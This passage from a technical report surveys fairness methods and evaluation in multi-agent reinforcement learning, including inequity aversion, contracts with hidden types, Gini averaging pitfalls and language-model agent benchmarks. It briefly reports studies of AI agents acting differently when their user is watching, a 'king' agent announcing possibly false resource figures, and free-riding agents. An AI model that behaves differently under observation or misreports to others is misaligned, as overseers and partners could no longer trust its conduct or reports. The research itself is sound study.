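The tests used independent Q-learners and ten trials per setting. In one version of Harvest, five agents earned 1.5 per apple and five earned 0.5. Agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent for 25 steps. With ordinary inequity aversion, the low earners fell behind, received heavy penalties and stopped moving, leaving the apples to the high earners. With *social value orientation*, which penalises an agent when the ratio of its reward to the others' rewards departs from a target, low earners mainly shot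 high earners.

With all three changes, both types of agent collected apples and fired their beams less. In Coins, a two-agent game in which taking the other's coin hurts its owner, the modified agents learned to collect only their own coins, and learned this faster than ordinary inequity-averse agents. Improvements were similar when the agents differed in their actions instead of their rewards, for instance when half had a wider beam.

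The three changes improved cooperation, but the normalised comparison can treat unequal earnings as fair. If both types of agent in Harvest eat the same number of apples, one still earns three times as much as the other, and the comparison counts this as fair. The range is also based only on the rewards an agent has experienced, which may be lower than those it could achieve. An agent that others have always kept away from the apples may never have had a smoothed reward above 1, so it appears to be at its full potential as soon as it reaches 1 again. The researchers set the factors by hand and did not test the three changes separately, so it is unclear which matters most.

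### Combining altruism and fairness

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* gives each agent a utility that rewards both high and equal returns. For two agents it is

(w Rᵢ^ρ + (1 − w) Rⱼ^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where R is an agent's return from the current step onwards. The weight w sets how selfish the agent is. The formula is a weighted version of the generalised mean used for alpha-fairness, so a lower ρ gives more priority to the lower return. Using future returns means that an agent that has just cleaned the river does not look poor when apples are about to grow.

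The better evidence comes from Cleanup with two agents and ten random seeds. In a hard version, where cleaning failed half the time, both agents learned to clean in nine of ten runs, compared with two of ten for inequity-averse agents. Together they earned 0.31 per step, while the inequity-averse agents earned 0.14. Their equality score was 0.77, which corresponds to a split of about 62 to 38. The inequity-averse agents scored 0.60, or about 70 to 30. In the normal version, both agents learned to clean in six runs, compared with three for inequity-averse agents, a difference that could be chance. The Harvest comparison used a single seed and is too weak to rely on.

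More altruism led to more cleaning, while a stronger preference for equality spread the cleaning and the rewards more evenly without changing the total amount of cleaning. But extreme altruism made the split of both less equal. The main results used w = 0.3, so each agent weighted the other's return more than twice as heavily as its own, which an owner who is free to choose w has little reason to accept.

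### Choosing the coefficients

All of these methods choose their weights by searching for what works. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. *Fairness over Equality* used α = 3 and β = 0.05 in Harvest, but α = 0.05 and β = 0.1 in Coins. The ratio of envy to guilt is 60 to 1 in Harvest and 1 to 2 in Coins, so the weights cannot represent a stable view of what is fair.

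Tuned weights can also fail in new runs. Mohamed and colleagues selected weights on three seeds, then trained on eight others. In Commons Harvest, inequity-averse agents that saw the true rewards ended with a total return of −1,935, about the amount that 38 successful fines would subtract per episode. They had almost stopped harvesting or were firing at one another. In Clean Up, a strong guilt penalty made these agents stop eating apples.

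Whoever tunes the weights must also choose a measure of success, which is a choice of welfare function. In Clean Up, Mohamed and colleagues chose different methods depending on whether they judged by total return or Nash welfare. They also ran a control that only rescaled each agent's own reward. This control had the highest Nash welfare in Commons Harvest, so a gain in that game need not come from taking other agents' rewards into account.

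### When agents cannot see each other's rewards

Most of these methods require each agent to know the others' rewards, which companies may have no reason to share. Mohamed and colleagues remove that requirement by having each agent learn to predict its own reward from what it observes and does, then apply the same model to others' observations and actions. For example, an agent that has eaten apples can recognise that another agent eating one has just earned a reward. In their most successful form of inequity aversion, the agent also estimates how much it would expect to earn from the other's position.

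In Clean Up, this produced a fairer result than the true rewards did. Each of the five agents ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. Nash welfare was 270, equal to the average return, and the total return was about 12% below the maximum of 1,530. The estimate of future rewards mattered because an agent that has just been cleaning seems far behind when judged on past rewards alone.

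The method still needs everyone's observations and actions during training. When observations were limited to a 15 × 15 window around each agent, inequity aversion failed because the estimates of future earnings became misleading. A simpler benevolent preference kept working. In making these estimates, each agent also assumes that others value things as it does. When two of the five agents valued apples twice as highly, they ate about as many as the others and ended with about twice the return, even with access to the true rewards.

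### Agents without the preference

A preference for fairness can leave an agent open to exploitation. In the first Prisoner's Dilemma above, suppose agent 1 has β = 0.5 and agent 2 has β = 0. Agent 2 always gains by defecting, so agent 1's best response is to defect too, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. *Patience or Fairness?* (Duffy and Munoz-Garcia, 2009) shows that this holds whenever at least one player cares too little about inequity. If agent 1's cooperative policy was fixed before it met agent 2, agent 1 gets −5 and agent 2 gets 0.

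Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable" and found that cooperation worked only when these agents made up a large share of the group. An envious agent is harder to exploit because it fines agents that earn more than it does, but its fines lower everyone's rewards.

Repeated interaction reduces the problem because the threat of punishment gives even an agent without guilt a reason to cooperate, provided it is patient enough. If both agents defect forever after any defection, selfish agents cooperate in this game when γ is at least 1/3. With β = 0.1, half of what a single round requires, the threshold falls to 0.2. Duffy and Muñoz-García (2012), in the published version of *Patience or Fairness?*, therefore describe fairness as a substitute for patience.

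## Checking a trained system with partial information

An evaluator has to check whether a joint policy trained on a common objective or on modified rewards is fair. This report has so far usually assumed that the evaluator knows every agent's true return. In practice, agents may see only part of the state, they may not see one another's rewards, and the evaluator may not know the agents' true rewards, costs or abilities. Only the last of these prevents the evaluator from calculating the return vector.

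### What each gap hides

If agents see only part of the state, an evaluator with a full record of rewards can still measure efficiency and equity as usual, but needs to test stability differently. The search for a better policy should use only what the agent observes. In a card game, a search that sees every hand will find improvements that no real player could make. The result holds only while the agent's information stays limited in the same way. For example, the mediator's plan for Chicken is stable only while neither driver knows the other's instruction.

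The source of agents' information also matters. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, had four language-model agents share a renewable resource for up to 12 rounds. One of them, the king, acted last and could take everything that was left. With GPT-4o, the resource lasted all 12 rounds in each of five runs when the other agents saw the true stock, but in only three of five when they relied on the king's announcement, which could be false. Five runs are too few to establish the size of this effect, but an evaluator who relied on the king's figures could also be misled.

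If agents cannot see one another's rewards, the evaluator can still test both the division of rewards and its stability, because an agent's best response depends only on its own reward. It is harder to know whether the division will last when conditions change, because agents cannot detect and correct a gap in rewards unless they exchange estimates, for instance by gossip averaging. The evaluator can test whether they correct such a gap by giving one agent a head start and measuring whether the gap closes.

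The third gap, not knowing the agents' costs, is more serious. Suppose two agents each do one job of the same kind and receive a payment of 10. The job costs agent 1 one unit and agent 2 six, but only the agents know this. The payments have a Gini coefficient of 0, while the gains (payment minus cost) are 9 and 4, with a coefficient of 0.19. The payments also don't show whether the jobs were assigned efficiently. If agent 1 could do both jobs at a cost of 1 each, the total gain would be 18 instead of 13.

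A hidden cost distorts the Gini coefficient even if it is the same for every agent, because the coefficient depends on where zero is set. According to *On the bias of the Gini estimator* (2025), adding a constant a to every return multiplies the coefficient by μ/(μ + a), where μ is the original mean return. For example, payments of 12 and 8 have a coefficient of 0.1. If each agent also has a hidden cost of 5, their gains are 7 and 3, and the coefficient is 0.2.

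Some claims remain testable without the true costs:

- Equality of payments, as long as nobody presents it as equality of gains.
- Limits on the gap. If each cost lies between 0 and 6, payments of 10 leave gains between 4 and 10, so the gap is at most 6.
- Whether each agent does at least as well as it would by refusing. If agents can refuse and have learned to do so when it pays, acceptance is evidence of this. Changing the payment also narrows down the cost, since an agent that accepts 7 and refuses 5 probably has a cost between 5 and 7.

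### One contract for agents with hidden abilities

In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) try to equalise outcomes without finding out the agents' abilities. A *principal* pays agents for what they produce. Each agent i has a type θᵢ that multiplies its raw reward rᵢ. The principal observes the output θᵢrᵢ but not the type.

At every step, the principal offers all agents the same share α of their output, between 0 and 1. An agent that accepts receives

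αθᵢrᵢ − c,

where c is a fixed cost of acting, and an agent that refuses receives nothing. The principal keeps the rest of the output. For given actions, the share only moves wealth between the parties. It can change the total only by changing what the agents do.

The principal maximises its own profit minus λ times the variance of everyone's accumulated wealth, including its own. A comparison method instead maximises profit plus λ times the agents' total output. All parties learn together with PPO, but the principal learns more slowly because it could otherwise cut the share to zero before the agents learned to refuse.

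Suppose the agents produce 4 and 2 in the first step and acting costs nothing. Their wealth is then 4α and 2α, and the principal's is 6 − 6α. The variance is

(56α² − 72α + 24)/3,

which is lowest at α = 9/14, or about 0.64. The agents get 2.57 and 1.29, and the principal gets 2.14. Whatever the share, agent 1 gets twice as much as agent 2 in this step. A common share can even out their wealth only over time, for example by being higher when the less productive agent is about to earn something.

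The first experiment used a version of the Coin Game. Two agents move around a grid and earn 1 for a coin of their own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. Each reward is multiplied by the agent's type. The table gives averages over five runs, with the principal counted as a third party.

| Contract | Total wealth | 1 − Gini | Lowest wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal that maximises profit | 3.4 | 0.200 | −0.2 |
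| Fixed share of 2/3 | 45.5 | 0.947 | 11.2 |
| Output bonus, λ = 12 | 43.0 | 0.852 | 6.9 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 1 | 45.5 | 0.992 | 14.7 |

The variance penalty gave almost perfect equality without reducing the total, but it left the poorer agent worse off than with no contract. Without a principal, the two agents had 44.6 in total, and the poorer one had 18.0. Under the variance penalty, no party can have averaged more than 45.5 − 2 × 14.7 = 16.1. Tłuczek and colleagues include the principal because a principal that kept everything would otherwise count as fair. But the near-perfect score then depends on giving a third of the wealth to a party that collects no coins, which is a good reason to publish the agents' own figures alongside the combined ones.

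In the second experiment, two agents with private skills and hidden inventories gathered resources, traded them and built houses. A variance penalty with λ = 0.1 raised total wealth to 306, compared with 181 for a fixed share, and doubled the lowest wealth from 38 to 76, but it did not improve equality (0.913 compared with 0.917). With λ = 1, equality rose slightly to 0.922, but total wealth fell to 152. The runs with λ = 0.1 varied widely, and the published averages have no intervals. The Coin Game is therefore better evidence that one contract can equalise wealth.

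### Does proportional fairness need perfect information?

Proportional fairness can be evaluated without perfect information, because it is the sum of the logarithms of the returns and can be calculated from the return vector alone. Tłuczek and colleagues chose equality as their goal partly because they believed that proportional fairness and individual fairness both require perfect information to evaluate, but they are mistaken about proportional fairness. Zimmer and colleagues apply it in a model where each agent observes only its own users' rewards. Reuel and Ma describe a weighted version for recommender systems that uses people's feedback on the items they receive.

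The wealth figures used to calculate variance or the Gini coefficient in the contract experiments are also enough to calculate proportional fairness. If hidden costs made those figures wrong, all three measures would be wrong. Proportional fairness requires positive wealth, but this is a mathematical condition that doesn't call for extra information. Proving that a policy maximises proportional fairness would require knowing which other outcomes are possible, as it would for maximin.

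The claim about individual fairness is more accurate. Individual fairness requires similar agents to get similar outcomes. Formally, the distance between two agents' outcomes can be at most a constant times the distance between the agents themselves. If the distance between agents depends on hidden types, payoffs alone are not enough to confirm that the criterion holds.

An evaluator with partial information can sometimes show that a system fails to treat similar agents similarly by putting two copies of the same agent into it. The distance between the copies is zero whatever their type, so any systematic difference in their outcomes violates the criterion. *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (2024) shows that such differences can arise through learning. In its model of a hiring market, equally qualified candidates can end up with different pay because of their initial strategies, even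 if the firm starts by offering each of them half of the surplus.

### Why asking about costs invites misreporting

An evaluator who doesn't know the agents' costs could simply ask. Suppose the two agents with costs of 1 and 6 share a budget of 20, and a rule sets payments so that their reported gains are equal. If ĉᵢ is agent i's reported cost, its payment is

10 + (ĉᵢ − ĉⱼ)/2.

If both agents report their costs honestly, the payments are 7.5 and 12.5, and each agent gains 6.5. But every unit that an agent adds to its reported cost raises its payment by half a unit. If agent 1 also reports a cost of 6, both payments return to 10 and the real gains return to 9 and 4. From the reported costs, the evaluator now calculates a gain of 4 for each agent.

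Offering a menu of contracts instead can make it worthwhile for each agent to choose the one meant for it, but cannot also equalise their gains. If the contract meant for agent 2 pays p for the job, agent 2 gains p − 6. Agent 1 could take the same contract and gain p − 1, so its own contract must leave it at least 5 better off than agent 2. This gap shrinks only if agent 2's contract involves less work. Equalising gains for the same work therefore requires independent evidence of costs, such as metered energy use.

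Tłuczek and colleagues train contracts that do not require agents to report their types, but agents might still exploit these contracts, for example by delaying work until the share is high. Tłuczek and colleagues leave deceptive agents to future work.

Honest answers can also fail to reveal a disadvantage, because the people affected may not realise it. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) finds that people lose money when a weaker AI agent negotiates for them against a stronger one. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees in four parallel markets. In two of the markets, each person's agent was equally likely to be Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

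Random assignment of the two models showed a price difference that did not appear in participants' fairness ratings. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than the other model as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was the midpoint between unfair to one side and unfair to the other.

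### Averages that hide inequality

Even with the right rewards, an evaluator can get the wrong answer by averaging in the wrong order. With two agents, the Gini coefficient simplifies to

G = |u₁ − u₂| / (2(u₁ + u₂)).

In the Battle of the Sexes with five runs at (10, 7) and five at (7, 10), the formula gives 3/34, or about 0.088, for each run. Averaging the runs first gives 0, because gaps in opposite directions cancel before the formula takes the absolute value.

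If each run is equally likely to end at either meeting, averaging over more runs makes the result look fairer. The coefficient of the average vector is typically about 0.02 after ten runs and 0.007 after 100. This coefficient measures the ex ante fairness of the training process, not the fairness of any one trained system.

An ordinary confidence interval does not solve this problem. In the example, the 95% interval for agent 1's average return over the ten runs is about 7.4 to 9.6, although agent 1 received either 7 or 10 in every run.

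*Hidden Agenda* (2022) found a similar split in a game where a team of crewmates tries to complete tasks and identify an impostor. Ten training runs that differed only in their random seeds produced three patterns. In three runs the crewmates mostly won by voting, in two they mostly won by completing tasks, and in the other five the impostor mostly won. One side dominated in each run, but an average over all ten would make the game look balanced.

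### Noise that looks like inequality

Calculating the coefficient for every episode leads to the opposite error. Suppose both agents have a true average return of 8.5, and each agent's return varies independently between episodes with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 3. The difference between their returns then has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of

√(3² + 3²) = 4.24.

The average absolute difference is √(2/π) times the standard deviation, or 3.39. Dividing this by 2 × 17 gives a coefficient of about 0.10, and variation in the total between episodes raises it to just under 0.11. Noise alone therefore makes an equal pair look more unequal than a pair that always meets at A.

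If the agents compete for the same rewards, one agent's good episode tends to be the other's bad one, which makes the gap larger. In the extreme case, where their returns always move in opposite directions by the same amount, the coefficient from noise is 0.14.

Averaging each agent's returns over M episodes before calculating the coefficient divides this noise by √M. The table compares the possible orders of averaging and calculating for ten runs of 100 episodes each. The first column of results assumes no noise within a run.

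| Order of calculation | Half the runs at (10, 7), half at (7, 10) | Equal agents with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all runs, then calculate Gini | 0 | 0.003 |
| Average within each run, calculate Gini, then average over runs | 0.088 | 0.010 |
| Calculate Gini for every episode, then average | 0.088 | 0.10 |

Only the middle order separates the two cases, so an evaluator should freeze the policies, average each agent's return over many episodes, calculate the index for that run, and only then summarise the index over runs. Single-episode figures are relevant to ex post fairness, but they depend on luck as well as the policies.

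To estimate how much of a run's coefficient could be noise, the evaluator can shuffle the agents' returns within each episode, average each agent's shuffled returns over the episodes and recalculate the coefficient. Repeating this a thousand times shows what values to expect if an agent's identity has no effect on its returns. If the real coefficient is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, noise is an unlikely explanation.

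Raw coefficients are not comparable between groups of different sizes, because the highest possible value for n agents with non-negative returns is (n − 1)/n, which is 0.5 for two agents and 0.9 for ten. If the agents are a sample from a larger population, the coefficient is also a biased estimate of inequality in that population. *Bias analysis of a linear order-statistic inequality index estimator* (2026) notes that this bias is worst in small samples and highly skewed populations. *Exact finite-sample bias, variance, and MSE of normalized scale-invariant inequality indices* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of indices, the direction of the bias can depend on how the returns are distributed, so no single adjustment works for every distribution.

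### How many runs are enough

Extra episodes reduce the noise within a run but don't show what other runs would have learned. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the 95% interval for the average score was about ±90% of the average with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites an analysis of Atari games in which comparing averages from five runs, without accounting for uncertainty, produced false positives more than half the time.

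The survey also describes a common remedy, the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of runs before averaging. This makes sense for comparing typical performance but can be misleading when measuring fairness. If two of ten runs leave one agent with almost nothing, the interquartile mean of the Gini coefficient excludes both runs.

The number of runs needed depends on what rate of unfair results is acceptable. If one run in five is unfair, the chance of seeing no unfair runs is 33% with five runs, 11% with ten and 1% with twenty. Even if all ten of ten runs are fair, the true rate of unfair runs could be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

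An evaluator can compare two training methods by running both on the same random seeds and analysing the difference for each seed. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) explains that this makes the comparison more precise if the two methods' results rise and fall together across seeds, and loses nothing if the results are unrelated.

### A checking procedure

The following tests cover different ways in which a fair-looking result can fail.

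1. *Fix the criterion beforehand.* Before training, write down whose returns count, their units and zero point, the time span, the fairness criterion, and what result would count as a failure. Include a minimum level of efficiency and decide how to handle special cases. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that the ratio of lowest to highest payoff often leaves out agents that earned nothing, so excluding someone completely may not lower the score. Plan a comparison with random play too, since that is what exposed the poor turn-taking in their race for a prize. Fixing a criterion prevents selective reporting, but the criterion itself may still be a poor one.

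2. *Publish the return vector of every run.* Give each agent's average with an interval based on episodes within that run, then show how the indices vary between runs. This can miss hidden costs and rare outcomes that no run happened to produce.

3. *Search for profitable deviations.* Run the test for a Nash equilibrium on each agent, using its original reward and only what it can observe. Start each search from several initial policies and measure any gain on new episodes. Finding no gain is weaker evidence than finding one, because the search may have missed a better policy. The test also says nothing about agents that deviate together.

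4. *Swap roles and starting positions.* If an advantage stays with the position, the environment is the likely cause, and if it moves with the policy, the policy is. Where agents differ in their preferences or abilities, swap only the features that should not matter, such as starting points. A policy may also do badly in a new position just because it never trained there, which a swap alone cannot distinguish from a real disadvantage.

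5. *Pair agents from separate runs.* In the example with five runs at each meeting, pairing agent 1 from one run with agent 2 from another makes them miss each other in 50 of the 90 possible pairings. Both average 4.33, so their average returns are still equal but only about half as high as before. Results with training partners can be a poor guide to results with others. In *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), the correlation between win rates in self-play and against random opponents was only 0.47 across ten runs. This test reveals incompatible norms, but it can miss a convention that all runs share because they used the same algorithm.

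6. *Vary the environment.* Change the layout, the number of agents and the supply of resources, as well as the conditions of the test itself. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) compared negotiations with and without the user present. The payout of the user's agent was higher with the user present for all eight models in a buying-and-selling game and an ultimatum game. In two games about dividing several items, the average effect was close to zero. No set of variations covers everything that may happen after deployment.

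### A benchmark with hidden rules

Among recent benchmarks that report equity for language-model agents, *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this procedure. It adds hidden rules to the two apple games, Cleanup and Harvest. In OpenCleanup, agents must discover which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste. In OpenHarvest, an apple's colour and ripeness determine its value and how quickly it regrows. Each game has more than 57 million possible sets of rules.

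Teams of five agents play five trials of up to 400 steps under the same rules and can keep notes between trials. Each agent sees only an 11 × 11 area, cannot communicate with the others and never sees their scores. The first two information gaps are present, but the third is not, because the evaluator knows the rules and all the scores.

Guo and colleagues calculate the Gini coefficient within each trial before averaging and plot it against the average return, which keeps efficiency and equity separate. They measure how cleaning is shared with the *effective number of cleaners*, 1/Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is agent i's share of the cleaning. This equals Jain's index multiplied by the number of agents, so it is 5 if all five agents clean equally and 1 if one agent does all the cleaning.

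Eight models played in teams of identical copies. In both games, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average return and one of the most even distributions of returns. GPT-6-Sol's returns in OpenCleanup were just as even but much lower. For nearly every model, fewer agents did the cleaning as the trials went on. The total amount of cleaning stayed high with Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, which suggests that some agents specialised in it. With four other models, both cleaning and returns fell, which suggests free-riding.

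Identical copies of a model could get very different results. In one trial, a GPT-6-Luna agent ate 39 apples without cleaning, while another cleared 49 patches of waste and ate none. In OpenHarvest, every team ran out of apples before the trial ended.

The researchers also put five different models in one team. In OpenCleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning and earned far less than it had among copies of itself, while the models that cleaned least gained most. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except the Claude Opus 5.5 team. In OpenHarvest, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped leaving apples to regrow because, according to its notes, the others took them, and its return fell to their level. Neither result would have appeared in tests that used only teams of identical copies.

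The main weakness is that each model played only three episodes per game, each with one set of rules. In the mixed teams, positions rotated between episodes, so each model played in at most three of the five positions. Guo and colleagues warn that the Gini coefficient is less reliable when agents eat few apples, and a coefficient from a single trial is also noisy.

Because the coefficient is calculated within each trial, it also doesn't show whether the same agents lose every time. If a different agent did the cleaning in each trial, the agents' total returns over all five trials could be nearly equal even if the coefficient was high in each one. Publishing each agent's return in every trial would settle this. A search for profitable deviations would show how much each agent could gain by cleaning less.
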